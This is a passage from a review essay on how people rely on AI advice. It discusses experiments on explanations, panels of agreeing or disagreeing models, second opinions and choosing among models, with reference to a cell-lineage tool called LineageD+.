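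Some participants may also have paid little attention to the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that its researchers had wrongly assumed everyone would read all the explanations in detail. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found something similar with written explanations for fact-checking. People said they had used them for 55.5% of the AI's correct answers but only 48.1% of its wrong ones, where they needed them more. The type of explanation made no significant difference to overreliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which probably describes the same experiment, is more hopeful about the results because earlier written explanations had misled people and these did not. That is an improvement, but these explanations still didn't help people catch more errors.

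The defence doesn't explain every failure. The apartment formula described the model completely and exactly, and people still did worse with it. Inexperienced participants aren't always the problem either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), visual explanations produced only a slight, non-significant improvement in how well people's reliance matched the AI's accuracy.

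### When displays have helped

The successful displays gave people something to compare with the case in front of them. Typical Kannada digits make a misread digit look out of place, and matched regions let people check whether two birds have the same markings. A heat map shows which parts of the image influenced the prediction, but the user still has to work out whether those parts support it.

The benefits also appeared where people could see a mismatch but could not easily have named the right answer themselves, as with the birds and the Kannada digits but not everyday objects. A specialist's work may include both kinds of case. Examples might not help an experienced biologist with an obvious pair of sister cells, but could help with a cell that has two plausible sisters. No experiment described here tested this with specialists.

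Attention to the case itself also seems to matter. The apartment formula stopped being harmful when people made their own estimate first or saw an alert. Similarly, four of the six biologists who used LineageD+ usually had a sister cell in mind before they looked at the proposed one, though nobody had asked them to. The order of the steps may therefore matter as much as the design of the picture, and it is much easier to change.

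These conditions come from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways, so they are better treated as guesses to test than as rules. For example, the warning about false cues helped only people who saw concept scores, so telling users what to look for is not enough if the display doesn't show it clearly.

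## How people respond to several AI advisers who agree or disagree

People who see several models' predictions can also see whether the models agree. Disagreement might prompt them to look at the case more carefully, while unanimous agreement might persuade them that they don't need to look at all. The LineageD+ study couldn't separate these effects because every biologist saw all five models' predictions. Several experiments can, because the researchers randomly assigned people to different numbers of advisers or hid the disagreement from some of them.

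### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) come closest to the missing comparison in *More Isn't Always Better*. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, 260 of them for the part of the study that varied the number of advisers. Each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three tasks: whether someone in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet their partner again.

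Participants read a profile, gave a first answer and rated their confidence. They then read predictions from one, three or five AI advisers, shown one at a time, each with a short written explanation. After each prediction, they had to pick out the features that the adviser had relied on, so they could not skip the details the way four of the six biologists did with LineageD+. After seeing all the advice, they gave a final answer.

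The advisers were decision trees, which predict by applying a series of simple checks to a profile. Tsuchiya and Baba trained many trees on 500 cases and kept only those that got exactly 35 of the 50 test cases right, which left 30 to 36 trees per task. The trees for each task form a small Rashomon set, and each participant's advisers were drawn at random from it. GPT-4o wrote the explanations from the three features that contributed most to each prediction.

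Every tree was exactly 70% accurate on the cases people saw, so any difference between the groups had to come from the number of predictions and how people used them.

| Task | People with one adviser | People with three advisers | Any one adviser alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 70.6% | 73.7% | 70% |
| Dating | 64% | 68% | 70% |

Three advisers were significantly better than one on the income and dating tasks (the income figures are averages and the dating figures medians). The number of advisers made no significant difference on the recidivism task. Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time on average across the three tasks.

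The income result supports showing people several predictions. People with three advisers did better than they would have by copying any single adviser, and none of the advisers was better than the others. Three advisers helped on dating, but people would still have scored about two points more by always copying one of them.

A majority vote would probably have matched or beaten the participants on both tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba report the majority's accuracy only separately for unanimous and split panels, so the overall figure has to be roughly estimated from their averages. On income, participants' final answers differed from the majority's in 11% of cases, and judging by the reliance measures, the majority was right in about six out of ten of those. The majority's accuracy was therefore about 76%, compared with 73.7% for the participants. The same calculation for dating gives about 75%,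 compared with 68%. For the single adviser, whose actual accuracy was 70%, the method gives 69% on income and 72% on dating, so it can be wrong by a couple of points. The income gap is therefore too small to be sure of, but the dating gap is probably real.

Five advisers gave no significant gain over one on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that small panels are best and that more advisers overload people. But the evidence for an ideal size is weak, because each group had only about 30 people. On the dating task, the gain from five advisers over one was close to significant (p = 0.064). Finding a significant gain with three advisers but not with five doesn't establish that three are better than five.

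Adding a fourth and fifth adviser may also have improved accuracy only a little. If the advisers' errors were independent, the majority of five would be right 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three. Trees trained on the same 500 cases share many errors, so the fourth and fifth probably raised accuracy by less than that.

### Unanimous and split panels

Tsuchiya and Baba count a person as relying on a panel when they follow its majority. For cases in which a person's first answer differed from the majority's, they measure how often people switched when the majority was right, and how often people kept their own answer when they were right and the majority was wrong. An ideal user would score 100% on both measures.

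The first number in each table cell is the share of people who switched to the majority's answer when it was correct, and the second is the share who kept their own correct answer when the majority was wrong.

| Panel | Income | Recidivism | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three advisers, unanimous | 90% / 21% | 54% / 42% | 59% / 32% |
| Three advisers, split 2–1 | 46% / 60% | 31% / 75% | 37% / 65% |
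| Five advisers, unanimous | 99% / 20% | 68% / 58% | 63% / 44% |
| Five advisers, split 4–1 | 80% / 51% | 35% / 50% | 43% / 62% |
| Five advisers, split 3–2 | 31% / 68% | 22% / 84% | 24% / 67% |

On the income task, people who had the right answer gave it up 79% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, but 40% of the time when one adviser agreed with them. The pattern was similar on the other two tasks, although people were more inclined to keep their own answers. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest this was because participants felt that the stakes were high on recidivism and that a machine could offer little help with dating.

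People keep their answer more often when a dissenting adviser agrees with them, whether that answer is right or wrong, so dissent does not reliably protect against errors. On an income task, the share of people who switched to a correct majority's answer fell from 90% to 46% when the panel was split.

People were poor at telling right panels from wrong ones. On income, they switched to a unanimous panel's answer 90% of the time when it was right and 79% of the time when it was wrong. On the other two tasks, they switched slightly more often when the unanimous panel was wrong than when it was right (58% against 54% on recidivism, and 68% against 59% on dating). Discrimination (d′), the signal detection measure of how well people told right panels from wrong ones, was about 0.5 with unanimous panels on income and slightly below zero on the other two tasks. With two-to-one splits, it was between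 0.05 and 0.2 on all three. Agreement mainly changed how willing people were to follow the panel. On income, the criterion, which measures this willingness, changed much more than d′ did, from about −1.0 with unanimous panels to 0.2 with split ones.

These values are rough because they average participants' individual rates, and few cases had both a correct first answer and a panel that was unanimously wrong. Some participants' rates must come from only one or two such cases. The negative values are probably noise around zero.

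Following a unanimous panel is often reasonable, because unanimous panels are usually right. People's accuracy rose significantly after they saw unanimous advice on recidivism and dating, but not on income, probably because their first answers there were already good. Tsuchiya and Baba acknowledge that heavy reliance on unanimous panels improved accuracy overall. It does harm when every model makes the same mistake. In such cases on income, people who had first answered correctly switched to the models' wrong answer four times out of five.

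After a panel split two to one, people were more accurate than before on all three tasks but less confident. Their confidence on the income task fell from 3.47 to 3.26 on a scale from 0 to 6, whereas a unanimous panel raised it from 3.90 to 4.41. A survey of users would therefore understate how much split panels helped.

Seeing five advisers' predictions improved accuracy on every task when the advisers split four to one, but on no task when they split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, and some participants did say that disagreement confused them. Their explanation has some support, because if the advisers' errors were independent, a three-to-two majority would be right as often as a two-to-one majority, which did help people. But if the advisers' errors overlap, they may split three to two mainly on profiles that don't contain enough information to settle the answer.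 There were also fewer three-to-two splits to analyse, which makes a small gain harder to detect.

Tsuchiya and Baba randomly assigned the number of advisers, but not whether the advisers agreed. Unanimous panels tended to occur on easier profiles, so some of the difference in people's behaviour between unanimous and split panels may be due to the profiles rather than the votes.

### Agreement without information

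A study of used-car prices avoids that weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking price of a car was reasonable or too high. All had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were dealers or professional appraisers. Three automotive experts had decided the correct answers.

The advice came from GPT-5.1, which assessed each car three times. One assessment used only the photographs and another only the specifications, such as mileage and age. The third used both and produced the overall recommendation. Half the participants saw only this recommendation. The other half also saw the two partial assessments, which sometimes disagreed. Some people in each half also saw written explanations.

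The display partly resembles LineageD+, which proposes one pairing and shows the votes beside it. But the two assessments came from one model given different data, while the votes in LineageD+ come from five models given the same data.

Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the overall recommendation was right 75% of the time, whether or not the partial assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no guide to whether the recommendation was correct. The researchers expected people to benefit most from seeing the partial assessments when they conflicted, because the conflict would serve as a warning.

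| Partial assessments | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agree, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagree, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagree, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Instead, seeing that the assessments agreed made people accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, and they caught a third fewer errors. Seeing a conflict had almost no effect. People were randomly assigned to see the partial assessments or not, so easier cars can't explain the difference within each pair of rows. This is the best evidence here that visible agreement itself makes people less critical.

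Richer displays raised the share of correct decisions slightly, from 61.8% with the recommendation alone to 66.9% with partial assessments and explanations. But the recommendation was right 75% of the time, so every group would have done better by always accepting it. Across all groups, people rejected a correct recommendation in 20.8% of cases and a wrong one in 9.7%, a net loss of about 11 correct decisions per hundred.

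Participants' rejections were only slightly better than random. Someone who rejected 30.5% of recommendations at random would reject a correct one in 22.9% of all cases and a wrong one in 7.6%. Participants' ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones hardly changed, with a d′ of about 0.31 for the plainest display and about 0.38 for the richest (calculated over all cases, because participants gave no answer before seeing the advice). The richer displays helped mainly because people rejected fewer recommendations.

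Written explanations seem less harmful than the partial assessments. They increased acceptance of correct recommendations from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong ones fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that was not significant. But Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that explanations affected acceptance differently for correct and wrong recommendations, so they don't claim that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

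Nobody told the participants that agreement didn't indicate whether a recommendation was correct for these cars. They also never found out which of their decisions were correct, and each saw only about four wrong recommendations. The experiment shows that agreement persuades people even when it has no value, but it can't show how much harm this would do in a system where agreement is a partly reliable sign.

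It is harder to explain why people didn't react at all when the assessments conflicted. They may not have known that a conflict could be a warning, and the written explanations didn't help, because each one gave reasons for its own assessment without addressing the other. The assessment from the photographs also tended to be that the price was reasonable, so a conflict may not have seemed very informative. Some people may never have looked at the partial assessments, but Mishra and colleagues didn't record whether they did.

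Another possible reason is that the screen still showed an overall recommendation. People who see two assessments conflict may reasonably assume that the recommendation already takes the conflict into account. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had no such recommendation and had to resolve the conflict themselves, and their behaviour changed a great deal when the panel split. If this explanation is right, the pairing that LineageD+ proposes for each cell could weaken the warning in the coloured bar beside it. No experiment has compared a display of votes with and without a combined answer.

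Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the partial assessments only when they conflict, which would avoid the false reassurance. Conflict alone changed nothing in their experiment, so this would not be enough. They also propose explaining why the assessments differ and how much less reliable the recommendation is when they do. A developer would first have to check that errors are more common when the assessments conflict.

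### Why agreement persuades

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. People may think the others are probably right (informational conformity), or they may want to avoid the discomfort of disagreeing (normative conformity). In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people went along with the group in 37% of trials when everyone around them gave the same wrong answer to an easy visual question. Since the correct answer was obvious, many of them were presumably avoiding discomfort.

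It isn't clear that software can make people uncomfortable about disagreeing with it. Tsuchiya and Baba found signs of two kinds of conformity in what participants wrote afterwards. One participant followed the majority because its view seemed more correct after several advisers had repeated it, and another felt obliged to go along. Others said they deliberately counted votes, which isn't social pressure.

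The ratings support the first reason more than the second. Average ratings of feeling pressured were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and were no higher with five advisers than with one. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine groups, the recidivism group with five advisers. People who rated the AI as more intelligent than themselves did so in two. About one of the 18 correlations tested would be significant by chance, so these results are weak evidence for either reason.

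A second part of the study tried to increase the pressure by giving another 88 people advice from three advisers with names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. A separate check with 61 people confirmed that these advisers seemed more human. The 88 people were as accurate as those who saw the plain version and relied on the advice as much, which suggests that making the advisers seem more human has little effect on accuracy.

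Liel and Zalmanson (2025) see a larger role for social pressure. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, they draw on four studies modelled on conformity research to propose that people defer to algorithms partly because workplaces and other institutions treat algorithms as legitimate. Such pressure would be almost absent in an anonymous online task and much stronger in a hospital that expects its doctors to use a tool.

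It is also unclear whether people who switch have changed their minds. A person can adopt the panel's answer while privately doubting it, and may return to their own view once the advisers are gone. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) calls this compliance, and treats it as a separate process from conversion, in which the person's own view changes. In the experiment, 127 people faced three AI agents in situations where all three disagreed with the person, one kept disagreeing, or a minority view gradually spread among the agents. The distinction hardly matters for catching an error, since the wrong answer is recorded either way, but it matters more for what an expert learns from years of using a tool.

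People seem to count advisers without considering whether they are independent. Mishra and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), a set of psychological experiments. In these, people treated agreement between dependent sources as if each source had reached its view separately, even after being told that only independent support should count. This is a serious problem for any display of several models, because models' errors usually overlap and a label explaining this might not be enough.

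A company could also manipulate people by running several copies of one model under different names and presenting their agreement as a consensus. Tsuchiya and Baba call this an artificial majority. Gathering a crowd of human advisers who agree would be much harder. A developer could also create an artificial majority by accident if they add a model that nearly duplicates an existing one.

### Second opinions

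In most everyday uses of several models, a person gets one model's answer and then a second opinion, rather than advice from a panel. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments on this and found that people who always saw a second opinion relied less on the AI in general. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from another person or another model. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, a second opinion that disagreed with the AI reduced reliance whether or not the AI was correct.

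A lone dissenter had the same effect in the panels of three. Disagreement among advisers makes people keep their own answer, and whether that helps depends on how good the answer was.

Lu, Wang and Yin got more promising results when people could choose when to ask another person for a second opinion. In some cases, this reduced overreliance without making people reject more correct advice. A plausible reason is that people ask when they already have doubts about a case, which is when a second opinion can help. Similarly, one biologist using LineageD+ opened the detailed predictions only when she was unsure.

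Explaining each model's prediction may undo the effect of showing people that the models disagree. Mishra and colleagues report that Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024) found in *Dissenting Explanations* that overreliance could increase when people saw the disagreement along with the features that drove each model's prediction. This is a problem for the many users who ask for more explanation, as several of the biologists did.

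*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) did find a selective effect. According to Mishra and colleagues, inconsistencies within a single written explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers in particular. Readers can verify a contradiction inside an explanation, whereas a split vote doesn't indicate which side is wrong. That would fit the earlier finding that displays help when people can compare something with the case in front of them.

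Several answers from the same language model can also contradict each other, because these models generate text partly at random. In *One vs. Many* (2024), Lee and colleagues gave 252 people one, two or three generated passages that answered a factual question. Inconsistent passages lowered people's opinion of the AI's abilities but improved their understanding of the information, most clearly when there were two passages. Understanding a text is different from catching an error in a prediction, but the result suggests that disagreement can make people read more carefully and that more versions don't necessarily help more.

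### Many forecasts on one chart

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the public regularly saw charts of several research groups' forecasts of deaths. Each forecast was a line continuing the curve of past deaths, so readers could see the typical prediction and how much the predictions varied. These charts are more like the LineageD+ display than a series of written messages is, because viewers see all the models' predictions at once.

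*Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla and colleagues, 2023) tested charts that show several forecasts in three studies with 1,299 people. The studies varied the number of forecasts and their colours, and asked people how much they trusted the chart and where they thought the trend was heading. Trust rose with the number of forecasts and levelled off at about six to nine.

Even so, people trusted simpler charts most, such as those showing a single forecast or a shaded 95% interval. The shaded interval was also the most likely to lead people to predictions that didn't match the actual course of the pandemic, so people's trust in a simple chart doesn't show that they read it well.

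One study found that trust levelled off at six to nine forecasts, while another found that people were no more accurate with five written advisers than with one. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things, and reading a line on a chart takes far less effort than reading a paragraph and then taking a quiz. The number of models people can use probably depends on the format, so a limit found with one display shouldn't be applied to another.

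### People who know the subject

All of these experiments used members of the public. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, who lived in Asia, judged American incomes from 1994 and speed dates from the early 2000s. They had little knowledge of their own to weigh against three advisers' predictions, so deferring was often sensible. An experienced biologist who can see that two cells don't share the right kind of wall has a much better reason to reject them.

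No comparable experiment with domain experts seems to exist. The nearest evidence is from medicine and concerns how much detail a single AI system gives. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues on skin cancer diagnosis, in which more detailed AI output helped the less experienced users most. They also cite interviews in which clinicians accepted an AI's separate findings about an image more readily than its overall synthesis, because they preferred evidence they could weigh themselves. This preference is a reason to expect experts to like a display of several predictions, but it is not evidence that they would catch more errors.

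In the used-car study, participants who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong recommendations, with odds about 18% higher for each standard deviation of expertise. This suggests that knowledge helps, but Mishra and colleagues don't report whether the same people also rejected more of the correct recommendations. If they did, they may simply have been more confident in their own opinions. That is also a risk with biologists who have paired cells by hand for twenty years.

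## How people choose the most reliable model, and what understanding the models adds

All the advisers in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels were equally accurate, so participants could not gain by looking for the best one. Models in real tools usually differ in accuracy, so a person who sees several predictions may want to know which model to follow.

### One model for every case, or a different model for each

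A biologist could use one model for every cell, or choose for each cell which model to believe. In the hypothetical example below, two models propose a sister for each of 1,000 cells, 700 in the outer layer of the embryo and 300 inside it.

| Sisters proposed correctly | Outer cells (700) | Inner cells (300) | All cells (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 665 (95%) | 210 (70%) | 875 |
| Model B | 630 (90%) | 255 (85%) | 885 |
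| A for outer cells, B for inner cells | 665 | 255 | 920 |

Model B is the better single choice, but only by one percentage point. Switching between the models gains another 3.5 points and only requires the biologist to know which layer a cell is in. If the models' errors were independent, at least one model would be right about 983 of the cells. But to get all of those right, the biologist would have to recognise the correct sister whenever the models disagreed, which is most of the original task.

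People can understand a model in several ways, and not all of them help with these choices. They may be able to follow the model's steps from the input to the prediction, as people could with the apartment price formula. They may know which parts of the input affected the prediction, which a heat map shows. Or they may know where the model tends to fail, for example that model A is wrong about 30% of inner cells.

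A biologist who knows where each model fails can choose between the models, and a table could show this without explaining how they work. Other kinds of understanding help only if the biologist can use them to work out where a model will fail. Even so, the best-known experiments on choosing a model showed people what the models based their predictions on.

### Picking the better of two models from explanations

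*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions of any classifier. To explain how a classifier labeled a text, LIME makes many copies of the text with different words removed and records how the classifier's probabilities change. It then fits a simple linear equation to the results, and the words with the largest coefficients are the explanation.

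Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on two classifiers that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. According to slides on *Why Should I Trust You?*, the first classified 94.0% of the test posts correctly, but only 57.3% of a separate collection of texts on religion. For the second, the researchers removed features of the training posts that do not generalise. It classified 88.6% of the test posts and 69.0% of the separate texts correctly.

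The participants were crowd workers who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. They saw six predictions, each explained by six words, and decided which classifier would do better in the real world. *Why should I trust you?* (2016), a blog summary of the paper, reports that people chose correctly 89% of the time when LIME supplied the words and a second method picked varied examples.

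That is impressive, because anyone who went by the test scores would have chosen the wrong classifier. Someone who instead checked six of the separate texts and picked whichever classifier got more right, tossing a coin for ties, would have chosen correctly only about 66% of the time, assuming the classifiers' errors were independent.

The task suited explanations unusually well because one classifier relied on quirks of the dataset, and a person who knows a little about religion can recognise a word that has nothing to do with it. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023) describes a similar classifier with 92.4% accuracy and points out that such a quirk is hard to see from the score or the raw data.

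*Grad-CAM* (2016) reported a similar success with images. Its method, also called Grad-CAM, makes a heat map of the image regions that raised a network's score for a category, such as "dog". It finds these regions by tracing the score back to the network's final convolutional layer, which still records roughly where things are in the image. Untrained users could tell a stronger network from a weaker one by looking at explanations built on these maps, even when both networks made identical predictions.

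This is consistent with the finding that heat maps are a poor way to spot individual errors. A stronger network's maps may look more sensible on average, even though its map for a wrong prediction looks much like its map for a right one.

Both experiments asked people to compare one better model with one worse model. Recruiting more people would give a more precise estimate of how often they pick the better of those two, but it wouldn't show how often explanations would lead people to the better model in other pairs. For example, if people just prefer the network with the tidier maps, they will choose correctly whenever the better network has them.

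Later work gives reasons for caution. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) noted that researchers had still done very little testing of heat maps with users. In the dog breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw heat maps did not clearly reject a faulty classifier, even after a warning. Their task was harder in one respect than choosing the better of two models, because they had to decide whether a model was fit for use. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that LIME's explanations are also uncertain, partly because LIME tries only a sample of the possible changes to an input.

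### Choosing a model of hospital stays

*VMS* (He, Raj and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with people who knew the subject. The VMS tool compares models that predict how long a patient will stay in intensive care. The study used a decision tree, a random forest and two neural networks designed for data recorded over time. Each model received 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, for each of the patient's first 24 hours, or 336 numbers in total.

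VMS arranges these numbers in a grid with a row for each measurement and a column for each hour. The colour of each square shows whether the patient's value was above or below average. Two small bars in each square show how much the value raised or lowered the predictions of the two models the user is comparing. The bars come from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from the individual inputs.

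The 16 participants came from the medical field at one university. Most were at the start of their careers, and 11 did not use machine learning in their work. The researchers hid the chart of the models' overall performance so that participants would rely on medical knowledge, but they left scatterplots of the errors visible. The tool held data on 40 patients.

In one task, each participant picked a patient for whom the random forest and one of the neural networks made similar errors, then said which model made more sense.

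| | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage error on the 40 patients (lower is better) | 5.86 | 8.02 |
| Percentage error on 1,475 patients | 8.11 | 4.10 |
| Participants who preferred it | 3 | 12 |

The remaining participant preferred neither. Most people therefore chose the model that did worse on the patients in the tool but much better on the larger set. He and colleagues conclude that the grid helps people choose a better model from a small sample.

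But all 16 people again compared the same two models. Nine of the 12 who preferred the neural network said that it highlighted important measurements. The random forest gave no weight to most of the 336 numbers, so anyone who assumed that a model should use more of the information would also have chosen the neural network, the better model here. On a task where the simpler model was better, the same assumption would lead people to choose the worse one.

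Results were weaker on a harder task, in which participants ranked all four models for heart patients aged 66 to 70. The tool included only five patients in that age group. The models' rankings differed slightly overall (p = 0.045), but no two models differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons. On 126 patients of that age, the random forest was the least accurate of the four models, yet participants ranked it above the decision tree.

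Participants also disagreed about what makes a model sensible. When a model gave weight to the same measurement at several hours, two people considered this a strength and two a weakness. He and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people look for plausible explanations that fit their beliefs instead of accurate ones, and they noticed the same tendency in their own study.

The experiment had no group that chose a model without the grid, and none that chose from the models' errors on the 1,475 patients. Those errors would have shown which model had been more accurate, without anyone needing to study the bars. Explanations are more useful when few cases with known answers are available. There is little evidence on whether such tools work, because only four of the 16 earlier comparison tools that He and colleagues reviewed had been tested in a formal user study.

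### How many checked cases a choice needs

The 40 patients in VMS favoured the wrong model, which is a common risk with small samples. When two models are both right or both wrong about a case, it doesn't help anyone decide which is more accurate. Let d be the share of cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and let Δ be the difference between their accuracies. The number of checked cases needed is then approximately

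n = (1.96 + 0.84)² d / Δ²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of seeing a significant difference between equally accurate models at 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. If d is 10%, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Difference in accuracy | Checked cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,840 |
| 2 points | 1,960 |
| 5 points | 314 |

The random forest and naive Bayes in LineageD+ differ in accuracy by about two points, and a d of 10% is plausible. If each cell in a 64-cell embryo has a dozen neighbours, the embryo contains about 400 neighbouring pairs, so a biologist would have to check every pair in about five embryos. The real number is probably higher, because pairs from the same embryo are not independent.

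The same two models differ far more in recall, at 84% and 44%. If they miss sisters independently, about 54% of the true pairs will be found by only one model, and the biologist would need about 7.84 × 0.54 / 0.40², or 26, true pairs to detect the difference. The formula is rough for such small numbers, and an exact test would need a few more. The first round of a 64-cell embryo has at most 32 true pairs, so a single session could reveal the difference. The biologist would also have to count false proposals, since a model that proposed every pair would have perfect recall.

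Most of the differences between the five models are smaller. For example, the SVM has a recall of 61.0% and the neural network has a recall of 67.4%. By the same calculation, telling them apart would take about 880 true pairs, or the first rounds of at least 28 embryos. So the biologist was probably right when he told Hong that he would need a long time with the system before he could set the weights.

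Putting the predictions side by side can save much of this work. In the example with 1,960 cases, the models disagree on only about 196, and on a yes-or-no question one of them must be right in each of those cases. A biologist who checked only those cases would expect the better model to be right in about 118 and the other in about 78. Checking them is enough to choose between the models, but not to decide whether the better one is good enough to use, because it leaves out the mistakes that both models make.

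The biologist must also be able to find out the right answer, which may be impossible without a trusted tree to check against.

### Choosing among many models by a few familiar cases

Experts often know the answers to particular cases well and may want to judge a model by those. *BEAMES* (Das, Cashman and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for doing this and describes how an imaginary estate agent would use it to choose among 64 models that predict house prices. When she points at a house she knows, the tool marks the models that predicted its price correctly.

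The agent finds that a model with a low overall error gets most of her key houses wrong, while some models with higher overall errors get them right. She gives the key houses more weight and has BEAMES build new models. Some of these get seven of the eight key houses right, but their predictions for other houses are less accurate. For one test house, the predicted price is 141,345 and the true price is 99,322, an error of 42%.

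Seven out of eight is weak evidence when there are so many models to choose from. If each of 64 models had an even chance of getting any one house right, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one got seven or more right by luck would be 90%. Real models share errors, so the chance would be lower. But the agent had also told BEAMES to give these same houses more weight when training the new models, which makes the models' success on them even less informative.

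Das and colleagues recognise the risk of overfitting, in which a model fits the cases used to build or select it but does badly on new ones. They present no user study, so it is unclear whether real estate agents would notice overfitting. An agent may have good reasons to care more about some houses than others, but she already knows the prices of those houses, so she needs a model that works on similar houses she hasn't seen. She could test whether a model does this by keeping some of the houses she knows out of both training and selection.

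### Finding the cases on which models differ

People can't use overall scores to choose between models that tie. In *Visualizing the Implicit Model Selection Tradeoff*, He and Shaposhnik (2023) trained 15 models to predict which customers would pay late on a home loan. Five of them tied for the highest accuracy, at 74%. Two of the five, a logistic regression and a neural network, gave the same prediction for 98% of customers. Their accuracies across all these customers can't differ by more than two percentage points, so the choice between them hardly affects accuracy.

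In a study by He and Shaposhnik, two other models disagreed about 635 of the 1,975 test customers (32%). A third, very simple model, trained to predict these disagreements, produced rules that a loan officer could read. According to one rule, the first model predicts low risk and the second predicts high risk if a customer's external risk estimate is at least 71 and the customer has a past late payment on record. This rule identified all 352 customers whom only the second model considered high-risk, with 15 false alarms. Another rule identified 207 of the 283 customers whom only the first model considered high-risk, with no false alarms.

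These rules help people choose a model case by case because they describe which customers the choice affects. They don't show which model is right about those customers, but a developer could find out by counting how many of the 352 actually paid late. If one model was right about 58% of them, 352 customers would probably be enough to show that it was right more often.

Differences between models can be much easier to establish within a group than overall because they are often larger there. In the example with inner and outer cells, a biologist would have to check about 440 outer and 125 inner cells to learn which model is better in each layer, assuming independent errors. Learning which model is better overall would take about 16,000 cells. But a search through many groups will turn up some in which one model is ahead by chance, so the biologist should choose the groups in advance or confirm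 the result on new cells.

He and Shaposhnik acknowledge that a short rule can't always describe how two models differ, and that images or text might need other methods. They wrote mainly for model developers and did not test whether the rules help anyone make better choices.

### When seeing both results is confusing

*Comparing Native and Non-native English Speakers' Behaviors in Collaborative Writing through Visual Analytics* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes two experts in communication research who couldn't choose between two models' results. The experts studied how pairs of native and non-native English speakers write together. The models sorted the writers into groups with similar habits, such as looking up information or translating before writing.

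An early version of the tool had a button for switching between the two algorithms' results. The researchers found this very confusing because the groups differed and they didn't know which algorithm to trust more. Chen and colleagues then replaced the button with a single view that draws boxes around writers whom both algorithms put in the same group. It leaves the other writers outside the boxes for the researchers to place by hand.

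Chen and colleagues conclude that "mere juxtaposition is not enough" and that analysts who lack technical knowledge of each model need help interpreting several models' results. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The two researchers who became confused had seen the results one at a time instead of side by side. Four researchers and eight graduate students later tried the finished tool, but no comparison group used a different one.

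The task also had no single correct answer. Researchers can sensibly group writers in more than one way, so checking could not have shown which algorithm was right. Biologists are in a similar position when experts disagree about the correct tree. The boxes remove the need to choose an algorithm, but they also draw attention to agreement, which people tend to trust even when it is uninformative.

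### Whether experts need reasons or only a record of failures

Some of this evidence suggests that experts don't need explanations to choose a model. A table of how often each model fails on each kind of case gives them enough information, and they can use it without training in machine learning. The table could also settle disagreements like the one between participants over whether a model should use the same measurement at several hours. Explanations can even do harm, as the apartment price formula did.

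But a record of failures is useful only if new cases resemble the old ones. The classifier that scored 94.0% on the religious posts had the better record but was the worse choice for other texts. Checking thousands more posts from the same source would only have made people more confident in it. *LIME*, a web page about the method, lists other ways test scores mislead, such as when information that should be unavailable leaks into the training data, or when the way people collect the data creates patterns that don't exist elsewhere.

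Knowing the reasons behind a model's predictions can help an expert foresee such failures. Some participants in the hospital study pointed out that a patient who receives a lot of oxygen is probably on a breathing machine, which makes breathing rate a poor guide to the length of stay. A doctor who sees that a model relies heavily on breathing rate can therefore suspect that it will do badly on these patients before it makes any mistakes. Similarly, one of the biologists in Hong's study questioned the models' assumption that all the cells in a round belong to one generation.

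These people needed to know what information the models used and what it meant in medicine or biology, but not how the models combined it. A list of a model's inputs and assumptions may therefore be more useful to a domain expert than an explanation of its mathematics.

A domain expert's suspicion of a model can still be wrong. Machine learning experts who responded to the hospital participants' comments argued that a model may simplify reality in ways that look wrong but do little harm. A doctor who rejected every model with an unrealistic assumption might therefore reject the most accurate one. When outcomes are available, the developer can test the doctor's suspicion by comparing the models' errors on patients with and without breathing machines. The expert's reasoning may be the only warning of errors on a kind of case that nobody has labelled yet.

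## Whether a person does better than a simple combination of the models

A person who can't tell which model is best can average the predictions, or take a vote if the answers are categories such as "sisters" and "not sisters". A computer can do both without help, so an expert who studies the separate predictions has to improve on the average or vote. Hong's study couldn't show whether the biologists did, but psychologists and weather forecasters have made similar comparisons.

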